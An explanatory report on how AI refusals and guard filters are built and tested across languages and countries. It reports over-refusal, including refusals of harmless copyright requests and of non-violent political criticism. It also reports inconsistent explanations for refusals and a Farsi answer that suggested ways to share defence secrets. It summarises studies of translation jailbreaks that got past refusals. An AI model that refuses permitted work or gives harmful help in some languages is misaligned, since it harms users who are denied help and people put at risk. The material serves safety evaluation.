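# Designing and testing language-model defences across languages, cultures and user groups

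## How language-model defences work and why most are built in English

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model that can explain a tax form can also explain how to hurt somebody, so the companies that offer these models add defences, which are any mechanisms that keep a model from giving harmful help. The two main defences are refusal, where the model declines requests it was trained to turn down, and filters, which are separate classifiers (often called guard models) that check requests or answers and can block them. People use these products in many languages, but developers have built and tested most of the defences in English.

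### One request through the system

Suppose a shopkeeper in Kano, in northern Nigeria, asks a chatbot how to keep rat poison away from children, in a message that starts in Hausa and ends in English. An input filter first scores the message for how likely it is to be harmful. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the message. Otherwise the message goes to the model, usually along with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company that the user does not see. The model answers or declines. An output filter then checks the answer, often while the model is still writing it, and can cut it off. The shopkeeper gets help only if the exchange passes every check.

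Deployed systems are more elaborate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes a fast classifier that flags conversations touching on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and a slower model that checks them and blocks dangerous answers. In higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the numbers the model computes as it writes and can pause the answer while a second check runs. Accounts that set off the monitors may be reviewed or suspended. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, hands some flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. More than 95% of sessions with Claude Fable 5 involved no such handover, according to a company statement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

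Models learn to refuse in a stage of training that follows their initial training on general text. Developers collect prompts, label them under a written policy, and pair each with the kind of answer they want, which may be full help, a safe partial answer or a refusal. Training adjusts the model until such answers become likely. In a further round, the model writes two answers to the same prompt, a person or another model following written principles picks the better one, and training makes answers like it more likely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions workers from data platforms who do this preference selection, while OpenAI lists synthetic examples and examples from real use among its training material for biology. The model acquires a tendency, rather than a rule it looks up, to decline requests whose internal representations resemble those of requests it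 was trained to decline. Developers have to check for each model whether a Hausa request's representation is close enough to that of its English counterpart to produce the same refusal.

A filter also learns from labelled examples, but it produces a number. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, use a very simple design as one component:

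score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is a list of numbers the language model computes while processing the text, w is a list of weights learned in training, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Other filters, such as *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), generate a policy label instead.

Turning a filter's score into a decision requires a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for one of their filters so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They also tried a two-stage arrangement in which a filter that needs little compute checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a more accurate filter. Their final system kept the two stages and flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a silent trial, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation.

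*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out that a badly calibrated filter may score hostile prompts higher than ordinary ones on average and still place many of them below a cautious threshold. The paper concerns instructions hidden in text that a model reads, but other filters can have the same problem. If a filter gave Swahili requests consistently lower scores than English ones, it could rank every harmful Swahili request above every harmless one and still block almost none of the harmful ones.

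### Misses and false positives

The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that a defence lets through. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it refuses or flags. Researchers call it over-refusal when the model itself declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, as might happen with a question about rat poison. The figures below are invented and describe a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

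| Defence | Harmful, stopped | Harmful, let through | Harmless, stopped | Harmless, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Answers everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Filter, low threshold | 95 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
| Filter, high threshold | 80 | 20 | 2 | 98 |

A defence can reach a miss rate of zero by refusing everything, or a false-positive rate of zero by answering everything, but nobody would deploy either. The two filter rows describe the same filter at different thresholds. A company that moved from the high threshold to the low one could truthfully report that misses had fallen from 20% to 5%, even though the filter itself had not improved.

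The table also understates the problem of false positives, because half of its requests are harmful. Suppose instead that only 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 requests, the filter at its high threshold would stop 80 of the 100 harmful ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so about 96% of the requests it stopped would be harmless. This is why developers worry about even fractions of a percent in the false-positive rate on real traffic.

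Published tests show the same trade-off. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, tested the safeguarded versions of two OpenAI models on both kinds of request. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. The miss rate therefore fell by about half, while the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 4.7%. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on how dangerous the remaining misses are and whose harmless requests are refused.

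Adding layers reduces the share of harmful requests that get through but increases the share of harmless requests that are stopped, because a request must pass every layer. Three independent layers that each miss 20% of harmful requests would together miss 0.8%. If each wrongly stops 2% of harmless requests, together they stop 5.9%. These figures hold only if the layers fail independently. Layers trained on the same English examples might all fail on the same Hausa sentence, in which case three would protect little better than one. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that they fail together less often.

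Layering defences can greatly increase false refusals. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counted a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt got no answer, whichever layer was responsible, because users cannot tell which layer blocked a prompt and have no reason to care. The undefended model refused 8 of 100 harmless test prompts. The number unanswered rose to 26 with a guard model added, and to 39 with an instruction that primed the model to refuse.

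### Languages, dialects and the people who use them

A low-resource language has little text or labelled data available for training, however many people speak it. Hausa, for example, is low-resource despite having tens of millions of speakers. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) uses a six-class scale that Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2020, and reports how many of the safety datasets it surveys include at least one language from each class.

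| Class | What its languages have | Share of datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 5, Winners | Extensive data of all kinds, industrial and government support | 89.7% |
| 4, Underdogs | Abundant raw text, limited labelled data, active researchers | 69.2% |
| 3, Rising Stars | Enough text to benefit from pretraining, too little labelled data | 48.7% |
| 2, Hopefuls | A small but growing set of labelled datasets | 28.2% |
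| 1, Scraping-Bys | Minimal resources, weak digital presence | 20.5% |
| 0, Left-Behinds | Virtually no usable data | 7.7% |

These shares overstate coverage, because a dataset counts towards a class even if only one in twenty of its languages belongs to that class. They also do not distinguish between dialects. Krasnodębska and colleagues had to merge Brazilian with European Portuguese, and all regional varieties of English with one another, because many papers do not specify which variety they tested. The statistics therefore count Nigerian English as English, whether or not anyone has tested a defence on it.

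People also mix two or more languages in one message, as the shopkeeper did, which is called code-switching. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes it as a normal way of communicating in African settings. Many Arabic speakers type Arabic in Latin characters, known as Arabizi. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests should include both code-switching and Arabizi, and cites work in which refusals held up in standard Arabic script but not in Arabizi. Part of the difficulty comes from how models read text, which is in chunks called tokens. Words in rarer scripts, or in languages that pack a lot of grammar into each word, tend to break into many small fragments that carry less meaning. Lemofouet and colleagues link this to less reliable refusals.

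Culture, country and user group also matter to a defence, and are easy to confuse with language. Culture affects what words mean. In South-East Asia, as Yong and colleagues note, "banana" can be an insult for people of Asian descent who have supposedly taken up Western ways, and even a filter that handles English perfectly may interpret the word only as the fruit. Countries differ in their laws, institutions and products. Arabic is an official language in more than twenty countries, while Singapore has four official languages and several cultures. User groups span languages, cultures and countries. For example, OpenAI sets stricter limits for users it believes to be under 18 and looser ones for vetted security researchers.

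Real failures often combine several of these. Lemofouet and colleagues report that a model working in Hausa recommended toxic local products as safe for people. A tester who had only translated an English list of household dangers into Hausa would probably never have asked about those products.

### How English became the default

Each stage of the work has added to the preference for English. Refusal training needs labelled examples and preference pairs, and Lemofouet and colleagues name the shortage of preference data from native speakers as one cause of weak defences in low-resource languages. According to Krasnodębska and colleagues, filters such as Llama Guard also learned mainly from English data that reflects Western norms. As for rules, Yong and colleagues found almost no multilingual research on policy or privacy.

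Safety testing, like the training data, has been mostly in English. Yong and colleagues found 24 models with system reports among the top-ranking models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Of these models, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in more than one language.

Some developers now test in several languages. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on harmful and harmless requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of responses to harmful requests were harmless, but this headline figure combines all seven languages and could hide a much weaker result in one of them. If each language had equal weight, six at 99% and one at about 69% would produce the same figure, though nothing indicates that this happened.

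Yong and colleagues made the fullest count of the imbalance in research. They searched for papers from 2020 to 2024 with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main meetings for research on language technology. They checked nearly 300 by hand, discarded 28% as irrelevant, and recorded which languages the rest studied. The last column here is calculated from their counts.

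| Year | English only | Other languages or several | Share not English-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 14% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 27% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 15% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 24% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 23% |

Yong and colleagues call this a growing gap, and the absolute difference did grow from 5 papers to 83, but the share of work beyond English has hardly moved since 2023 and was never high. Chinese, the second most studied language, appears about a tenth as often as English. Smaller languages mostly appear in papers that cover many languages at once. Afrikaans, for example, features in one paper, alongside about thirty other languages. Every paper on languages other than English names them, but 50.6% of the English-only papers never mention that their language is English, so readers can easily mistake a finding about English for one about language models in general.

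The method has biases that could understate or overstate the field's focus on English. Yong and colleagues picked these venues because they expected more linguistic variety there than at machine-learning conferences, so the wider field may focus even more on English. But the count would also miss a study of hate speech in Hindi if its abstract never used the word "safe".

The 2026 survey by Krasnodębska and colleagues reviews 43 studies of model safety in languages other than English, dating from June 2021 to June 2025. The studies cover 111 languages, but Chinese, French and Italian appear most often and some languages appear only once. About 86% of the studies measure how existing models behave, while only 11 of the 43 propose a remedy. They name and define categories of harm so differently that pooling their results is hard. Krasnodębska and colleagues also report that smaller models tuned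 for one language often behave more safely than larger multilingual ones, which suggests that increasing model size will not be enough to close the safety gap between languages. More remedies have appeared since then. In August 2026, Lemofouet and colleagues described more than a dozen, but judged the evidence for African languages poor.

A designer who takes an English-tested defence to Kano or Dhaka can keep the order of the layers and the procedure for reviewing accounts without much worry, because neither depends on the language people write in. The rules may need changes. The learned parts are the most uncertain: the model's tendency to decline, the filter's scores, and a threshold someone chose using other people's conversations. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that literal and culturally adapted prompts in the same language lie close together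 inside a model, but both connect only weakly to the patterns associated with safety in English. That evidence is correlational and does not show how often a defence will fail in practice. The designer still needs a way to find out which parts will work in the new setting.

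## Deciding what to refuse everywhere and what depends on place

Someone has to decide what a model should refuse in Kano before a designer can measure whether it refuses properly in Hausa. A policy written for American users mixes rules that hold everywhere with rules that hold only in the United States, and translating it carries both into the new language. It is better to sort the rules first, into roughly four kinds: harms to refuse everywhere, matters governed by local law, matters of social norm, and the manner of refusing.

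### Four kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | Example | Where to build it | What the system must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everywhere | Help with mass-casualty weapons or child sexual abuse | Refusal training, plus a filter category that is always on | What the answer would enable |
| Local law | Copyright terms, gambling | System instruction or filter policy for one country | Jurisdiction and date |
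| Social norm | Taboos about gifts, food or the dead | Labels from local annotators, or a system instruction describing the audience | Who will read the answer |
| Manner of refusing | A blunt or an indirect "no" | Preference pairs in each language | Language and setting |

Annotators in every language can label requests that should be refused everywhere in the same way, because no custom makes helping with them acceptable. The labels become preference pairs in which the refusal is the better answer, and deployers should not be able to switch off the filter category for these requests. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), which explains how the company adapts ChatGPT to particular countries, rules out enabling violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution and mass surveillance wherever the models run.

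Rules from local law belong in parts of the system that a company can change by country. Training them into the model is risky because its learned tendencies persist wherever it is used. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, warns in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) that businesses building on a model may struggle to override restrictions that its developer trained in. Local law can also supply test cases. Lemofouet and colleagues describe ML-Bench, which bases its safety tests in 14 languages on regional regulations.

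A model seldom needs to refuse a request because of a social norm. Suppose someone asks for gift ideas for a business partner in Beijing and the model suggests a clock, which many Chinese people associate with funerals. The model should suggest something else or mention the association. Local annotators can rate the original suggestion below either of these answers without marking the request as harmful. A filter based on this taboo would block harmless requests from people shopping for clocks.

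How a model refuses also needs its own labels. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a safety test that several governments' AI institutes ran together. Refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct "no", which the report attributes to politeness. A developer can teach a model how to refuse in each language with pairs of refusals from which native speakers choose the better wording.

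### Global and local harm

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, brought the distinction between global and local harm into red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its failures. They paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts, about 900 in each, and to label each prompt as global or local. People across the world recognise a global harm as harmful, while understanding a local harm takes cultural or historical knowledge, because it targets a particular group or depends on local speech. One Filipino example is an argument against schooling for the Badjao, an indigenous people whom the education system has left out.

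Annotators marked 34% of the 7,419 prompts as local. The share ranged from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. It was 42% in English, so local harms are common in English too. The differences between languages may partly reflect annotators understanding the instruction differently.

To turn these labels into training data, Aakanksha and colleagues sampled 50 global and 50 local prompts per language and had a language model write variants. Two models answered each variant, and GPT-4 picked the better answer. The researchers then trained Aya 23 8B, a small multilingual model, in six of the languages. About 15% of the training examples concerned safety, and the researchers varied which kind of harm those examples covered. The results below are for their best-balanced method, which trains first on the preferred answers and then on the pairs of answers.

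| Safety examples in training | Fall in harmful answers to local prompts | Fall in harmful answers to global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 59.3% | 66.2% |
| Local only | 71.1% | 77.8% |
| Both | 59.7% | 64.3% |

Training on one kind of harm clearly helped with the other. The finding that local examples worked best for both is less certain, because the mixture of both kinds did slightly better on local prompts when the researchers trained on preferred answers alone. The absolute level of safety is also doubtful, because human annotators judged 30.5% of the best-balanced model's answers to a sample of prompts harmful, while GPT-4 judged only 14.4% harmful. In French, harmful answers to local prompts rose after training even though the total number of harmful answers fell.

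The word "local" can mislead people writing rules, because it can refer either to the knowledge needed to recognise a harm or to the rule itself. A prompt demeaning the Badjao is as wrong in Oslo as in Manila, so the rule against it applies everywhere, even though recognising it takes local knowledge. Copyright rules, by contrast, change at the border. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) has the same ambiguity when it separates general harm from cultural harm, which it defines as damage to a culture through misrepresentation, marginalisation or erasure. A slur on Bengalis, for example, is still unacceptable outside Bengal.

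Other work separates what to refuse everywhere from what depends on place. *SafeWorld* (2024) contains 2,342 queries about cultural norms and laws in 50 countries, and grades answers on whether they are appropriate, accurate and complete, which suits rules that vary by place. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) runs two tests for each of ten countries. One has 450 adversarial prompts about harms that take a local form, for instance through local platforms. The other hides local taboos inside 100 ordinary tasks to test whether a model notices them.

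*ScopeBench* (2026) tests how models handle the scope of a norm. It labels each norm universal or specific, based on outside sources. A model can inflate a norm's scope, by treating one culture's custom as binding on everyone, or deflate it, by treating a universal norm as mere custom. Nineteen of 21 models gave harmful responses more often to statements that deflated a norm than to statements that inflated one. Every model had a harmful-response rate of at least 29%, except one with anomalous refusals. Adding "respect local customs" to a system prompt pushes a model towards deflation, the error that most of these models already handle worse, so the instruction should also name the harms that no custom excuses.

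Labelling well also requires people who know the place. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), one red-teamer remarked that multilingual is not the same as multicultural. None of the 22 interviewees had done red-teaming with experts from outside computer science.

### Why language cannot select the rule

The governments' joint test treated a prompt about T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* as an attempt to violate copyright. The Canadian team prepared the prompts in Hong Kong Cantonese, using traditional characters and Hong Kong's cultural context, but judged the answers by the law and culture surrounding Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Eliot died in 1965, and Vij and colleagues explain that Canadian copyright in his work expired on 1 January 2016. Helping with the request therefore broke no rule in Canada, and a refusal on copyright grounds was a false positive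 that the test would have scored as a success.

In Britain, where copyright generally lasts for 70 years after the author's death, the poem remains protected until the end of 2035. Two Cantonese speakers, one in Vancouver and one in Manchester, could therefore send identical messages and fall under different laws, as could two English speakers. French is an official language in 27 countries, so a single copyright rule for French speakers would be wrong in many of them.

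Other signals indicate the relevant country better than language does, though none is perfect. A business that deploys the model can state in the system prompt which country it serves. An account has a country attached, and a network address suggests one, but people travel and use private networks. The user may also mention where the poem will appear. Even when the country is known, the answer depends on the use, since a student may often lawfully quote a few lines of a protected work. When the country is unknown, the system can still discuss the poem, summarise it and quote a short passage, then ask where the user intends to publish.

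This means a developer's label needs more than "copyright violation". It must also record the jurisdiction, the date the rule was checked, the intended use and the answer expected under those conditions. Training examples can then show the model helping when the system prompt specifies Canada and offering a summary when it specifies Britain. The filter category should cover reproducing protected works, with the copyright term supplied for each country, and should never list Eliot's title as forbidden.

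### Who should set the rules

The Oversight Board argues that a single human-rights baseline should govern models everywhere. It bases this on the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which all companies have a responsibility to respect human rights and should look for ways to honour them even where national law conflicts with them. On this view, a user in Bangkok has the same claim to political expression as a user in Boston, and a government cannot remove it by passing a law. The baseline gives much less guidance on ordinary differences, such as whether copyright should last 50 years or 70, or how a refusal in Korean should sound.

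Others would have each community set its own rules. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test of filters for African languages, argues for giving regions "a measure of sovereignty in defining acceptable behavior". It objects that most filters apply rigid categories, designed elsewhere, to people who had no part in writing them. It uses queries written by experts to derive policies that a filter can read and enforce. The Hausa case of toxic local products shows the appeal of this approach. The difficulty is deciding who writes the policy for a community, since a ministry, a religious council and a group of dissidents may all live in the same region.

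OpenAI combines a fixed core with local additions. The core is the list of severe harms above, plus commitments on manipulation, civic participation and privacy. In OpenAI's own consumer products, localisation may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. If ChatGPT must leave something out by law, it will tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues for relying on written rules because a company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to obey instructions only when they fitted its own view of the social good.

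OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, never allows localisation to override the binding rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". This exception is the weak point, because if a law forbids criticism of the government, the exception could leave little of the rule in force. Telling users that something is missing helps them, but it does not settle which laws the company should obey.

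This could soon matter in the United Arab Emirates. According to Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, OpenAI and G42, whose chairman is the brother of the country's president, have discussed a version in the local Arabic dialect that may carry content restrictions. One person who worked on the project told Semafor that the UAE hopes the chatbot will take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI's promises about facts and tone cover the products it offers directly to consumers. If G42 ran the chatbot, those promises might not apply, and OpenAI would have to rely on its broader commitments against manipulation and the erosion of civic participation.

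### Models that decline to criticise the powerful

Models can reproduce restrictions on political speech even when no government has asked for a local version. In March 2026 the Oversight Board sent seven kinds of request to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Each request named one of four targets (an office, a person, an institution or the government in general) in one of ten places. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising authority, while the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or barely enforce them. The Board sent each combination to each model five times, making 14,000 requests, and received 13,524 usable answers. Every request was in English and came from an Australian address, with the cloud providers' extra filters switched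 off.

Two of the requests were for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 34% of these requests when the subject was a restrictive place and 14% when it was a permissive one. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places. The estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 2.75 to 27.1) because there were only ten places to compare.

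The gap appeared only for non-violent criticism, so a general reluctance to answer requests about these countries does not explain it. The models refused 41% of requests for a yes-or-no political opinion for both restrictive and permissive places. They refused 92% of requests to justify or satirise violence against authorities in restrictive places and 94% in permissive ones. The gap varied greatly between models, and the Board gives separate figures for eight of the ten.

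| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast look best here, but they also had the lowest refusal rates for violent requests, at 72% and 73%. GPT-5.2 treated countries alike and still refused more than 97% of the violent requests, but it achieved this parity partly by refusing nearly a quarter of the legitimate criticism of every country.

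The models' explanations were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4 declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, sometimes giving the explanation that it would not target any political leader, but wrote all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to the monarchy, to a user who was apparently in Australia. It had applied the law of the country mentioned in the request, which is another form of the Eliot mistake.

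The Oversight Board could not determine why refusal rates differed between places. Training data, safety training and deliberate restrictions could all contribute. Local law alone does not easily explain the differences, because Taiwan protects political speech and still had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of critical requests about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive places. One plausible explanation is that models learn to avoid topics that appear alongside controversy, regardless of local law.

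Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, looked for the boundary between safety and censorship by changing the wording of prompts while keeping the topic the same. They built 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from tweets that Twitter had removed in five countries, either for breaking its rules or at a government's request. The rest came from a list of subjects sensitive in China, which they rewrote to fit six countries. For each prompt they wrote a neutral version that asked only whether the model could answer questions about the same topics. A model that refuses the original may be reacting to harmful content, but refusing the neutral version is harder to justify, and they count it as censorship.

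Most refusals disappeared under this test. GPT-4o refused 37.4% of the originals and 7% of the neutral questions, while Llama 3.3 70B's rate fell from 32.5% to 0.9%. The rate for a DeepSeek R1 model fell less, from 25.8% to 11.8%. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest refusal rate on the neutral questions, 26.7%, but 87% of its replies to them were irrelevant or nonsensical, and the rate is calculated from the remaining 13%.

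"Censorship" is a strong word for the remaining refusals. A model may decline a neutral question because the topic resembles something in its safety training, which would be ordinary over-refusal with no government involved. The seven models complied most with prompts about the United States and France and least with those about China and Russia, yet the paper concludes that refusals do not differ across countries. The Oversight Board's study gives better evidence on country differences because it kept the wording fixed and changed only the place and target. Neither study can establish a motive, but developers can fix the problem without knowing one. They can easily swap the country in an otherwise identical request, and an unexplained difference in the responses is a reason to revise the labels.

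### Legality, necessity and proportionality

Critics of localisation fear that it gives governments a respectable way to order censorship. Human-rights law provides a way to tell acceptable restrictions from unacceptable ones. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information, and any state restriction on it must pass three tests: legality, necessity and proportionality. The restriction must be set out in a public rule that is precise enough for people to know what it forbids. It must be needed for a recognised aim, such as protecting other people's rights, national security or public health. It must also be the least restrictive means that would work, and its benefit must justify the harm to expression.

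A narrow law against inciting violence can pass the test, but a law against criticising the king cannot, however clearly it is drafted, because shielding rulers from criticism is not a recognised aim. The UN Human Rights Committee, whose interpretation the Oversight Board relies on, regards laws that penalise criticism of authority as incompatible with the covenant. The critics are therefore right about a company that complies with a law simply because it exists, but their charge has less force against one that tests the law first.

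The tests also apply to refusals that no law requires. Refusing to write a flyer about the Thai king, for example, fails the proportionality test. The most sympathetic reason for refusing is that someone carrying the flyer in Bangkok could go to prison, but a warning would address that danger and leave the decision to the user. The danger is usually smaller for a user in Brisbane. Refusals that cite an unpublished policy also fail the legality test.

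Companies may struggle to apply these tests, which were designed for states and courts. A company has little means of checking a government's claim about national security, and it has a commercial interest in staying in the market. The Oversight Board has applied human-rights principles to individual posts on Meta's platforms, but it has 20 experts and time to deliberate, while a chatbot has to answer within seconds. A company can more realistically apply the tests when it drafts its rules, before any request arrives. It can then keep a restriction within the country that imposed it, as social media companies do when they block a post in one country and leave it up elsewhere. It can also tell users about the restriction and publish the government's demand. These measures don't help if a government insists on an illegitimate rule and threatens to ban the product. The company must then either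 refuse and perhaps leave the market, or comply and admit that it has failed the test.

A fixed core with local additions seems the most workable of the three positions, provided the core both forbids severe harm and protects peaceful political criticism. Communities are the best source of social norms and examples, but national law has to supply rules such as copyright terms. Each addition should require a written record of the law or norm, its aim, the milder options considered, the territory it covers, the notice users will see and a review date. OpenAI's commitments already cover the notice, but they would be stronger if the exception for legal compliance applied only to laws that pass the three tests.

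### When a different answer is a defect

Answers can also vary by language even when nobody has written a rule. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examined 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task. The sample drew equally on three Claude models and the 20 most common languages on the company's chatbot. A Claude model marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, appeared in each conversation. The researchers then reduced the values to four scales based on which ones tended to occur together, controlling for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

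Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most towards rigour in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. The scale from deference to caution is the most relevant to defences, and it was one of the two that varied least between languages. The study did not measure refusals of harmful requests, so it cannot show whether Claude is easier to misuse in Arabic.

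The four scales capture only about 15% of the variation in values. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* points out that Sonnet 4.6, which assigned the labels, was also one of the three models studied. Anthropic checked for language bias using 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule it out. If Sonnet 4.6 were more likely to label text as warm when it was in Hindi, this would produce some of the same pattern.

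Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality. Anthropic does not yet know how much of this variation is desirable, or what speakers of each language want. OpenAI's distinction between tone and substance helps in judging such cases. A Hindi answer that identifies the same fatal flaw as the Russian one but puts it more kindly is an adaptation. If the Hindi answer leaves the flaw out, or praises the plan so warmly that the reader misses it, the user has received worse advice.

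The joint government test found differences in both manner and substance between English and Farsi responses. Farsi refusals often explained first and refused later, which is harmless. But when a prompt proposed denying girls an education, the English answer condemned the idea, while the Farsi answer said girls could benefit from schooling and disagreed only faintly. In another case, a model refused in both languages to reveal defence secrets, but in Farsi it then recommended messaging apps for sharing such information. These observations come from a single annotator, but recommending the apps is plainly a difference in substance.

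A chatbot's factual answers can also change with the language of the question. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story about the Oversight Board's study, also describes research published in *Nature* in May. When asked whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT replied in English that it is not generally considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on the definition. Politeness cannot explain that difference. The researchers linked such differences to training text that governments had influenced, though they found no evidence that any government had set out to change what chatbots say.

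A developer can check for such defects by giving bilingual readers the answers in both languages and asking them to list the facts, the warnings and the final recommendation in each. Where the lists match, speakers of each language can decide how warm or direct the wording should be. If the lists differ and no written local rule explains the difference, the developer should treat it as a fault.

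## Measuring how well refusals learned in English hold in other languages

In 2023 two groups of researchers found that refusals learned in English often failed after translation. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated harmful English requests and sent them to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, under 1% of the requests succeeded in English, compared with under 15% in high-resource languages and 79% in low-resource ones. The 79% counts a request as successful if it worked in any of several low-resource languages, so the rate in a single language was lower. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. *Harm Is Behavioural,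 Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that this happened even when users were not trying to get round the defences. Companies have since replaced these models, so the rates do not describe current systems.

### Requests that a model handles safely in English

A plain miss rate for Hausa counts both requests that a model would have answered in any language and requests that got through because they were in Hausa. In *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the language. The October 2026 study covers ten widely used models, English and 78 low-resource languages. Migone left out every request that a model had answered unsafely in English, then measured how often the rest drew unsafe answers after translation. The mean rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

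Two imaginary models show how the measure works. Each receives the same 100 harmful requests in English and in one other language.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Let through in English | 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Let through in the other language | 35 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Safe in English, then let through in the other language | 27 of 90 (30%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| The same, for the 50 requests that both models handled safely in English | 10 of 50 (20%) | 14 of 50 (28%) |

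In the third row Model A looks worse, even though it lets fewer harmful requests through in both languages. Model B's failures in English improve its score because those requests are left out of the count. Comparing the models on the same 50 requests reverses the order. Migone tried three ways of conditioning on English safety, all meant to estimate the same quantity. Nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method, even though their answers were the same, so such a ranking is not a sound basis for choosing between models.

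The measure can also show a gap between languages where none exists. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer to one harmful request in five, at random, in every language. It will then answer unsafely in Hausa a fifth of the requests it handled safely in English, so it will score 20%, close to the bottom of Migone's range. Sending the same requests a second time in English would show how much of a score comes from chance.

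Translation software can also produce garbled text in small languages, and a model that answers a garbled request has not necessarily failed to refuse a harmful one. Migone found the highest failure rates in a subset of language families, in a similar order for all the models, but this order is confounded with poor translation, so the languages that look most dangerous may simply be the ones the software handles worst. The differences between models are better evidence because they remained under every control Migone applied.

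Testing with garbled machine translations shows fairly well how a model responds to an English speaker who uses translation software to get round a refusal, because that person would send much the same text. It is a poor guide to how the model responds to someone who writes Hausa as a first language.

Migone has ties to Welo Data, which sells multilingual training data and evaluations. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes what appears to be the same test, with the same number of models and languages, and ends by offering to evaluate customers' models. This commercial interest does not make the numbers wrong, but the company's marketing is less cautious than the paper. Welo Data wrote that human review and spot checks had ensured that the translations kept their meaning, and did not mention the confound. It announced the results in November 2025, so if the tests are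 the same, the models are at least a year old.

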